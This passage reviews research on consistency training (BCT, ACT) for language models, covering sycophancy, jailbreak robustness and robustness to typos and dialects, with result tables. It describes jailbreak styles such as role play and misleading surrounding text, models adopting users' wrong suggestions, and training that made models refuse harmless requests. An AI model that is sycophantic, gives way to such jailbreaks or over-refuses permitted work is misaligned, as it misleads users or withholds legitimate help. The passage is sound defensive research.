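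Variety in the training cue made a large difference. When the researchers used a single wording of the suggestion, the average reduction on held-out cues fell from 37% to 20%, not far above the control's 12%. A model that sees only one sentence can learn to ignore only that sentence, much as BiDAF seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph. This rule is less useful in training when the cue's wording and position vary.

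All nine cues appear in multiple-choice questions, and most of them draw the model towards a particular option. Chua and colleagues also tested a very different perturbation, rewording the question, and found that learning to disregard suggestions did not make the model's answers more consistent. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of a model's answers, which is zero if it answers all ten versions the same way and one bit if it splits them evenly between two answers. The average was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 for both the BCT model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement.

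### Smaller gains and side effects

Training without written reasoning also worked, though less well. When the perturbed prompts in the training data asked only for an answer, biased reasoning on held-out cues still fell by 30%. A developer could save money by generating short targets and still get most of the benefit. The proportion of BCT data mattered little. When 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were BCT data, biased reasoning fell by 34%.

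The researchers also checked whether BCT reduced coherent biased reasoning as well as clumsy reasoning. They read responses to difficult exam questions without knowing which model had written them, and counted those that followed the cue with a coherent argument. These made up 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. Coherent arguments for wrong answers are the most likely to persuade a human rater, so a method that doesn't depend on raters has an advantage in reducing them.

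Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control's fell to 61.1%, so the cues were probably not responsible. More worryingly, accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks in which the model was supposed to repeat a user's mistake. A model that has learned to ignore what users say about the answer may do so even when the task depends on what they said.

GPT-3.5 was the only model in these experiments. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* retested BCT on two newer models, with arguments for a wrong answer as the training cue and much harder test questions. BCT reduced the influence of five held-out cues on Llama 3.1 8B. It had no effect on average on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because the model became more likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as its own, the only test cue that spanned several turns. So the transfer that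 Chua and colleagues found doesn't occur with every model or every training cue.

### Training on activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared BCT with a method that trains a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Most language models pass text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a list of numbers kept for every token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A suggestion in the prompt can affect the answer only by changing these numbers.

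The team first used activation patching to test whether undoing those changes would help. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on a clean question and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same question with a suggested answer added, and replaced the activations at every layer and every position in the prompt with the saved ones. They stopped patching once the model began to write its response. The patched model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only one layer raised the figure to 65%.

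In the remaining 14% of cases, the patched model may simply have got the question wrong, or it may have used the suggestion after the patching stopped. Patching isn't a practical defence, because it requires the clean version of every prompt a user writes. But the result suggested that a model trained to produce the clean activations by itself would be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to adopt a user's view even when that view is wrong.

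Activation consistency training (ACT) tries to do this. Let $h_{\theta,l,t}(x)$ be the residual stream at layer $l$ and token position $t$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads the prompt $x$. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,l,t}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,l,t}(x) \right\|^2\right]$$

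The clean activations come from the model before training and don't change, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the perturbed prompt. The loss is averaged over all layers, but only over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the perturbed one puts a remark about a maths expert before it, the shared ending is the whole question. When the researchers tried to match activations at every position, training became unstable.

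This restriction can leave ACT with few positions to train on when the misleading text comes last, because the shared ending may contain little more than the marker that closes the prompt. ACT still helped with jailbreaks of this type, but less.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* notes that activations can exceed 100, which makes their squared differences very large, so it multiplies the loss by 0.0001 to prevent numerical problems. Irpan and colleagues chose the same weight because it worked well across models of different sizes.

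ACT uses no responses in training, so it skips BCT's step of generating one for each clean prompt, but it requires access to the model's internal activations. For BCT, the developer only needs to be able to sample from the model and fine-tune it, which is why Chua and colleagues could apply it to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service.

### Four ways to reduce sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight Gemma models. They also tested two alternatives. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the preferred response was the model's answer to the clean prompt, and the other was its answer to the perturbed prompt. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 responses that Chua and colleagues had collected.

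In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided a user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the same exam questions without suggestions.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 / 61.0 | 70.4 / 76.9 | 62.1 / 65.9 | 67.8 / 81.4 | 86.0 / 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 responses | 61.8 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 66.4 |
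| DPO | 72.0 / 60.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 89.6 |
| ACT | 64.0 / 58.6 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 |
| BCT | 61.7 / 61.6 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT each reduced sycophancy by roughly 10 to 15 points, usually with little effect on accuracy. Gemini was much less sycophantic to begin with. BCT improved its score by 3.2 points, while ACT improved it by 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. DPO did best on the smallest model and worst on Gemini, which became considerably more sycophantic.

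On Gemma 2 2B, ACT reached 64%, well short of patching's 86%. Patching replaced the activations throughout the prompt, whereas ACT trained only on the shared ending and could only approximate the clean values. Training only the second half of the layers lowered the score to 60%, which suggests that sycophancy doesn't arise in the later layers alone.

This experiment is a weaker test of transfer than Chua and colleagues' because, although the test questions were new, both training and testing used a user's suggestion. The main comparison also had no model fine-tuned on its own responses to clean prompts, so some of BCT's gain could have come from the additional fine-tuning. In GPT-3.5, fine-tuning on responses to clean prompts had reduced the influence of suggestions by 28%.

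ACT and BCT scored similarly but changed the model in different ways. BCT trains a model to answer clean and perturbed prompts the same way, but in Gemma 3 4B it pushed the activations on the two prompts further apart, whereas ACT brings them closer together. ACT hardly made the BCT target responses more likely.

Later results favour ACT more strongly. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train five open-weight models, including two that Irpan and colleagues had used. The table shows biased reasoning rates on their held-out test, in percentage points.

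| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 41.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 |

ACT almost eliminated the effect of the cues, while BCT made only a modest difference and made one model slightly worse. Gautam and colleagues trained small sets of added weights instead of the models' own weights. This might have affected BCT more than ACT, but they didn't test it.

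Their results also show that the near-perfect resistance to misleading cues that models had on multiple-choice questions after ACT carried over only partly to questions about opinions. In a separate test built by Anthropic, a user states opinions and then asks a related question, and a score of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The five models scored between 88% and 94% before ACT and between 74% and 88% afterwards.

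### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

Jailbreaks also fit the pattern in which a model responds well to the clean input and badly to the perturbed one. A model that refuses a plain request for instructions to make a drug may comply when the user asks it to play a character who never refuses. Its refusal of the plain request can serve as the training target for the role-play version.

Irpan and colleagues started with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and disguised them with role play, misleading text before or after the request, or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This removed cases in which the model's own response to the plain request would have taught it to comply, and left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

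The table below shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two columns of figures give attack success rates on harmful requests from two test sets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. The last two give the percentages of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak that the model answered.

| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
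|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

BCT reduced the success of ClearHarm attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which resemble jailbreaks in style, up from 2% before training. Refusals rose less on XSTest, whose requests only sound dangerous, but that increase is uncertain because it was measured on only 86 prompts.

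The training data probably explains much of the over-refusal. Every target was a refusal, and the experiment included no harmless requests in similar disguises. A model could therefore reduce its loss by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, even if the underlying request was harmless. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found the same problem when one label dominated their altered examples.

Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would fix the problem. Some BCT settings also caused fewer unnecessary refusals but gave less protection. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, added harmless prompts and report that this restored lost performance, especially for BCT.

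ACT's effect was weaker than BCT's, but it mostly didn't make models refuse more harmless requests. Its effect varied between model generations. It cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B. Both models answered slightly more harmless requests after ACT. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT teaches a model to recognise fewer unsafe prompts than BCT does, but with fewer false alarms.

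Training Gemini with the BCT and ACT losses together gave almost the same results as BCT alone. The average attack success rate was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, and the model answered about 76% of harmless requests in both cases. The weight on ACT's loss was so small that BCT's loss may have dominated the training.

The published scores combine jailbreaks from the training data with new ones, so the overall drop doesn't measure how well the training transferred to new jailbreaks. If new jailbreaks made up half of the ClearHarm attacks, at most 5.8% of the attacks using them could have succeeded, but if they made up only a tenth, up to 29% could have. Measuring transfer would require separate scores for the new jailbreaks, ideally by type.

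Gautam and colleagues found much less benefit from BCT against jailbreaks than Irpan and colleagues did. On ClearHarm, the attack success rate for Gemma 3 27B went from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced the same model's rate from 76.4% to 11.0%. The rate rose in three of Gautam and colleagues' five models and fell in two. The studies used different training prompts and tests, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but BCT does not always produce a large reduction.

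The same Gemma 3 27B model did improve on a problem it hadn't been trained on. After BCT on jailbreaks, misleading cues in multiple-choice questions influenced it 58% less. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both problems require the model to resist confident but misleading context. They tested this kind of transfer on only one model, though, and it would be odd for training to teach a general resistance to such context without reducing the jailbreaks it was meant to stop.

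### Do the responses need to be fresh?

Irpan and colleagues prefer a model's own current responses because stored ones can follow outdated rules or come from an older, weaker model. If a rail company requires its chatbot to mention refund terms with every booking, a developer using BCT first trains the model to follow this rule on ordinary requests, then generates new targets that already follow it. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues call this a major advantage that their experiments don't capture. The argument is a sound reason to regenerate the targets whenever the rules change, but another up-to-date model could also write them.

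The sycophancy results seem to support the concern about training on responses from older, weaker models. Gemini became more sycophantic after training on GPT-3.5's responses, and its accuracy on exam questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. But age alone may not have caused the damage. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than Gemini and came from another company, so its responses differed in style as well as quality. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy even rose slightly after the same training.

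In the jailbreak experiments, the older responses came from the previous generation of Google's own models, and neither source was consistently better.

| Model | Source of target responses | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 | 3.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 33.7 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 | 6.1 | 69.9 |
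| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 11.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Itself | 2.9 | 73.1 |

For all three models, the targets that stopped more attacks also caused more refusals of harmless requests. The differences may therefore reflect how cautious each trained model became more than how recent its targets were. A refusal is also short and simple, so an older model can probably write one almost as well as a newer one. Accuracy on exam questions was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with the older targets for all three models, but the margins of error overlapped.

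Research on how fine-tuning makes models forget earlier learning offers better support for self-generated targets. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training on a model's own outputs usually harmed other tasks less than training on reference answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), self-distillation prevented about 80% of the forgetting that regular fine-tuning caused, with similar results in Llama and Qwen models. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) also describes reduced forgetting as a benefit of learning from the model's own behaviour.

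*MixSD* (2026) proposes an explanation. Its hypothesis is that forgetting depends on how unlikely the target tokens are under the original model, which it measures with their average negative log probability:

$$\mathcal{N} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\theta_0}\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Even when its content is correct, a target in another model's style may contain many words that the trained model would rarely choose, so training must change the weights to reproduce the style as well as the answer. Training on the model's own responses avoids most of this unnecessary change. In BCT, the clean response may still be unlikely after the perturbed prompt, but mainly because of the cue that the model is supposed to ignore.

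This explanation depends on how unusual a response is for the model, not how old it is. It would fit both results from Irpan and colleagues if GPT-3.5's reasoning was unusual for Gemini but a refusal by Gemini 2.0 Flash was not. They didn't measure this, and the research on forgetting mostly concerns new tasks and facts, not resistance to perturbations.

The model writes all of BCT's targets before the first update, so they also become outdated during training. Han and colleagues' later method instead samples new responses as training proceeds. Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT to developers choosing between the two methods from 2025, mainly because it makes training simpler and keeps up with changing guidelines.

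## 2025–2026: typos, rewording and noise in large language models

A rail-booking model that has learned to ignore a wrong remark about Harrogate may still misread "trian". BCT made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to a user's suggestions but did not make its answers to reworded questions more consistent, so typos and rewording seem to need their own training. Fine-tuning on data without noise can also make a model more robust. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, this effect can be compared with the effect of adding noise, and the noise often contributes little.

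### Scrambled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, added noise at the stage when a model first learns to follow instructions. They fine-tuned four models that had so far learned only to predict text, using about 123,000 instructions with responses. They applied six edits to the instructions:

- deleting common function words such as "the" and "of"
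- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words at random
- replacing a quarter of the words with guesses by the language model BERT
- inserting extra words guessed by BERT
- misspelling a quarter of the words

Separate versions of each model were trained with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions perturbed and the target responses unchanged. The table gives the percentages of correct answers when every test instruction was perturbed. MMLU contains exam questions, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

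| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Clean instructions | Half perturbed | All perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
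| Qwen2.5 72B, BBH | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BBH | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

In six of the eight rows, perturbing all the training instructions gained less than a point over clean instructions. The standard deviation across three runs was mostly around half a point, so several of these gains could be due to chance. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for Qwen2.5 7B on BBH, but fine-tuning on clean instructions had lowered that model's score by 4.3 points. No amount of noise in the training data raised it above the score without fine-tuning.

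The table leaves out a third test, the GSM8K maths problems, because its scores are hard to interpret. After fine-tuning on clean data, Qwen2.5 7B solved 80.6% of the problems with unaltered instructions, 12.6% when a quarter of the instructions were perturbed and 44.6% when all of them were.

One result suggests that the models weren't learning to decipher noise. Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with all their words shuffled, then tested it on unaltered BBH tasks. It scored 62.3%, compared with 60.9% after training on intact instructions. They suggest that a model can often infer the task from the rest of the example. The edits changed only the instruction, so a long paragraph followed by a shorter version still shows that the task is to summarise.

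A booking request offers no such help, because the instruction itself contains the date and the destination. If a random deletion removes "Friday", the model should ask for the day. Training it to book Friday anyway would teach it to guess. Some of the six edits also destroy meaning. For example, Llama 3.1 70B failed a question about which sentence had the "correct" adjective order after BERT replaced "correct" with "following".

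Training and testing used the same six edits in equal shares, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer.

### Learning to read typos without writing them

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so a small misspelling can change their input a lot. GPT-2, an older model, represents "apple" as one token but "applle" as three. In *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025) tried to reduce this effect by training models further on web pages with artificial typos. They left about half of the pages clean and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in a randomly chosen share of the words in the rest.

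The standard loss is unsuitable here. It trains a model to predict every next token, so a model that reads "the 9 am trian from Leeds" would learn to write "trian". Kojima and colleagues therefore made two changes. They left the misspelled words out of the prediction targets. For the remaining words, they trained the model to give the same probabilities after the noisy text as a frozen copy of the original model gives after the clean text:

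$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\sum_{v} \pi_{\theta_0}\left(v \mid x_{<k(j)}\right)\,\log \pi_\theta\left(v \mid \tilde{x}_{<j}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the set of positions in the noisy text $\tilde{x}$ that belong to correctly spelled words, $k(j)$ is the position of the same token in the clean text $x$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The loss differs from the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities only by an amount that training can't change. In the example, the model learns to predict "from" after "trian" as the frozen copy does after "train". The method is consistency training on ordinary web text, with the model's own predictions as the targets.

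The frozen copy also makes the comparison with the original model fairer than usual. When training starts, the model matches its copy on clean text, so the same procedure without typos would not change the model.

Kojima and colleagues compared their loss with simpler ones. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B assigned news articles to the right topic after training with each loss.

| Further training | Clean | Edits used in training | New edits | Human misspellings |
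|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| Standard loss, clean text | 68.9 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Standard loss, noisy text | 4.3 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Same, but misspelled words not predicted | 63.3 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Full method | 83.8 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Skipping the misspelled words prevented some of the damage, but only matching the frozen copy improved on the original model. The model trained with the standard loss did badly even on clean text, which the researchers attribute to small training batches. A developer who trains with larger batches might see a smaller difference between the losses.

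The new edits were splitting a word with a hyphen, capitalising one letter and masking one letter. Across five models and two classification tasks, a mixture of these edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.1 points before training, and the method recovered 1.4 of those points. A mixture of the four trained edits lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, of which the method recovered 3.3. The method therefore transferred partially to the new edits, restoring about a fifth of the lost accuracy, compared with half for the trained edits. The new edits were also similar to the trained ones, since a hyphen inside a word is just another inserted character.

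The method also helped with real misspellings, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 1.7 to 3.2 points on four classification tasks. Kojima and colleagues note that larger models tended to gain less because noise hurt them less. They suggest that these models have already learned many common typos from the web.

### What fine-tuning on clean data achieves

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned each of their code-writing models in two ways, on about 30,000 programming requests and on perturbed versions of the same requests. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved from perturbed descriptions, with typos, word changes and rewritten sentences mixed together.

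| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on clean requests | Fine-tuned on perturbed requests | Perturbed minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 3.0 | 17.9 | 17.7 | −0.2 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 3.1 | 23.6 | 23.8 | +0.2 |
| CodeGen-2B | 4.7 | 14.3 | 14.7 | +0.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 3.2 | 25.4 | 29.3 | +3.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B, lower numerical precision | 3.1 | 31.3 | 33.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 20.2 | 45.2 | 42.4 | −2.8 |
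| Average | 6.2 | 26.3 | 26.8 | +0.5 |

Fine-tuning on perturbed data added only half a point of accuracy beyond clean fine-tuning. Compared with the original models, it more than quadrupled average accuracy on perturbed descriptions, a gain of 20.6 points, and cut mean relative degradation from 78.2% to 8.2%. Clean fine-tuning alone gained 20.1 points and cut degradation to 12.8%.

The half-point average advantage of perturbed over clean fine-tuning depends on counting CodeLlama twice, at two levels of numerical precision. CodeLlama gained more from perturbed data than any other model, and if its two results count as one, the average advantage shrinks to 0.1 points. DeepSeek-Coder, the best model in the group, did worse with perturbed data.

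Much of the fall in relative degradation from 12.8% to 8.2% reflects lower scores on clean descriptions, which averaged 30.9% after clean fine-tuning and 29.9% after perturbed fine-tuning. Relative degradation calculated from the average scores falls from 14.9% to 10.4%, but it would have fallen only to 13.3% if accuracy on clean descriptions had stayed at 30.9%.

Clean fine-tuning may have helped so much because the original models had learned mainly to continue existing code. Training on thousands of requests paired with solutions could have taught them to treat a description as a request, even when it was badly typed. If so, the half point is a better guide than the 20 points to what to expect in a dialogue system, since chat models have already had similar training. This is a guess, because all the test requests were for code.

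*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with one prompt template to label table columns still did worse with templates that were not in their training data. Training on several templates narrowed the gap considerably. A model trained with three extra templates on a third of the data matched one trained with a single template on all of it.

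### Uneven transfer in code requests

StarCoderBase-1B's relative degradation shows how much training on one level of edit helped with edits at another level. Lower percentages are better, and bold marks edits in the training data.

| Fine-tuning data | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 32.9 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Character edits | **12.9** | 15.1 | 7.3 |
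| Word edits | 15.2 | **3.5** | 1.8 |
| Sentence edits | 26.6 | 15.0 | **3.4** |
| All three levels | **17.8** | **8.4** | **5.0** |

Training on word edits seems to halve the damage from character edits, mostly because the model's score on unedited inputs is lower. Training on character edits improved neither relative degradation nor accuracy on word edits. RoBERTa had shown similar losses when it was trained on one kind of edit to statements about tables and tested on another.

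Training on a mix of all three levels worked better. The mixed model solved 16.6% of the problems with character edits, compared with 15.6% for the model trained on character edits alone and 14.3% for the model trained on clean data. It matched the clean-data model on word and sentence edits. When the test descriptions combined all the levels, however, it scored 17.7%, slightly below the clean-data model's 17.9%.

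Liu, Foundjem and colleagues also compared training on three character edits: random typos, swapped letters and random capitals. When the test problems contained typos or swapped letters, the model trained on clean data beat all three models trained on a single edit, including the one trained on the edit in the test. Random capitals, where clean fine-tuning had left the largest loss, gave the opposite result. The clean-data model solved 14.8% of those problems and the models trained on typos, swaps or capitals solved between 16.0% and 16.3%, so training on either of the other edits helped about as much as training on capitals. The test has 161 problems, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

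Perturbing 50% to 70% of the training requests gave the best balance between scores on clean and perturbed inputs across the models. Doubling the training data further reduced relative degradation in four of the six cases, but tripling it mostly brought no additional benefit.

### From random typos to real dialects

Dialects are a demanding test of transfer because they arose independently of the training noise. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, trained Llama 2 7B further on standard German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or with one of four kinds of noise. They then froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its activations using only standard-language examples, and tested the classifier on dialects.

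Two of the tasks were identifying the intent and the slots in requests to an assistant. The original model's classifier labeled the South Tyrolean request "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking. After training on random character edits, it correctly labeled the request as setting an alarm.

The table gives accuracy for intents and F1 for slots. The last column averages the gains over all nine combinations of language and task in the study.

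| Further training | German intents | German slots | Italian intents | Italian slots | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 14.7 | 70.4 | 18.1 | – |
| Clean text | 65.4 | 16.1 | 74.1 | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| Random character edits | 71.2 | 18.7 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| Sound changes typical of dialects | 67.4 | 16.9 | 75.5 | 19.5 | 2.7 |
| Words split into unusual tokens | 63.3 | 15.7 | 72.7 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
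| Random tokens substituted | 64.1 | 17.0 | 74.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 |

Srivastava and Chiang report improvements in 43 of 45 comparisons with the original model, but nine of those comparisons involve clean text. Clean text alone produced about two thirds of the gain from character edits, and the other three kinds of noise did no better than clean text on average. Surprisingly, random letters helped more than sound changes modelled on how dialects differ from the standard language.

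Training on character edits gave the largest gains over clean text in German, at 2.6 to 5.8 points. In Arabic, the results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.8. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic ones also differ in vocabulary and grammar. Karpukhin and colleagues had found a similar limit in translation, where training on random typos helped with human misspellings but not consistently with Reddit posts full of slang.

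Similar scores can also have different causes. Srivastava and Chiang measured how well each model predicted text and how similar its activations were for a standard sentence and its dialect version. After training on character edits, gains on the dialect tests correlated with more similar activations (0.81) but hardly at all with better prediction (0.01). Training on sound changes gave much the same pattern. After training on clean text or either kind of token noise, gains correlated weakly with better prediction (about 0.4) and not significantly with similarity.

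This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training on more clean text produces a better model of the language, while training on misspelled text makes the model represent different spellings of the same word similarly.

### Cleaning up the prompt first

A developer can have a model remove the noise from an instruction before answering it, rather than train the model to cope with noise. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) call this self-denoising in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. The model receives the perturbed instruction with a few examples of corrections and writes a clean version, which replaces the original. In the repeated form, the model corrects its own rewrite until nothing changes, up to five times. The researchers also fine-tuned a version on 2,900 pairs of perturbed and clean texts.

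They tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. A search program chose the most damaging edits, which either changed letters or replaced words with near-synonyms. The table gives the relative degradation, then the average share of that degradation that each method prevented.

| Method | Letters changed | Words replaced | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
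| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Training activations to match those for clean instructions | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned self-denoising, repeated | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Without fine-tuning, self-denoising recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to changed letters but only about a quarter of that lost to replaced words. The model may leave an odd synonym uncorrected because it is less obviously an error than a misspelling. Fine-tuning helped greatly with replaced words but made the results on changed letters slightly worse. Some of the fine-tuning pairs came from PromptBench, as did the test instructions, so the advantage of fine-tuning may be smaller on unfamiliar noise.

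Matching activations, which resembles ACT but uses only the middle layer, did better than untrained self-denoising when words were replaced but worse when letters were changed.

These tests suit self-denoising because the instruction was a fixed template, which the model could clean once and reuse for thousands of inputs. A chatbot would have to clean every new message, which would take at least one extra model call each time. It could also "correct" something the user meant. Alexa's table of rewrites made this mistake when it changed a request for one album into a request for another.

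### Comparing replies piece by piece

Consistency losses usually average over the whole response. If a booking system's reply to a perturbed request differs from the original reply only in naming the wrong day, the average barely changes. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a loss that gives extra weight to the part that changed most.

They split the output into segments at punctuation marks and represent each one by its average activations. An algorithm matches the segments for the clean input with those for the perturbed input and calculates how far the meaning of each has drifted. For $U$ segments with drifts $d_1$ to $d_U$, the loss is

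$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} = \bar{d} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)$$

The first term, $\bar{d}$, is the average drift, and the second approximates the largest drift. Suppose four of five segments don't drift and the fifth, which contains the date, drifts by 0.5. The average is only 0.1, but with $\beta = 10$ the second term is about 0.5. Training also includes the standard loss and a penalty that keeps the added weights small.

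Li and colleagues tested the method on summarizing news and medical articles altered with typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Mistral 7B's summaries of paraphrased medical articles lost 9.0% of their score for overlap with the reference summary, compared with 22.2% under SMART, an older method that compares whole outputs. But on a measure of meaning, they differed more from summaries of the unaltered articles than SMART's did. With the smaller T5 model the pattern was reversed, and typos lowered the overlap score by 32.3%, compared with 5.1% under SMART.

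Models trained on one collection of articles were also more stable than the alternatives when summarising another, but the kinds of edit were the same. Li and colleagues did not test the segment loss without the penalty on the added weights, so it is unknown how much the segments contribute.

### Subtracting the average effect of noise

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that random edits don't affect a model's internal numbers in purely random ways. Many of the numbers shift in a consistent direction, and a developer can estimate this shift and subtract it. If $M(x)$ is one of the numbers the model computes from a clean prompt, the corrected value is

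$$M^*(x) = M(x) - b, \qquad b \approx \mathbb{E}\left[M(\tilde{x}) - M(x)\right]$$

where the average is over many perturbed copies $\tilde{x}$. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. A clean question scores 1.0, but its misspelled copies average −0.5, so the model usually says "no". The shift is −1.5, and subtracting it restores the average to 1.0.

The correction also applies to clean prompts, which have no shift to remove. For example, it would raise a clean question's score from −1.0, a correct "no", to 0.5, a wrong "yes". To limit such harm, the researchers also tried a correction that varies with the input, which they calculated by linear regression from perturbed prompts and their clean versions. This requires access to the model's internals, but no correct answers or retraining.

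They tested it on classification tasks with two types of noise. One changed the layout of the prompt, and the other added typos, invisible or lookalike characters and stray markup.

| Model and noise | Accuracy lost to noise | Share of the loss recovered | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layout | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, layout | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, layout | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
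| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

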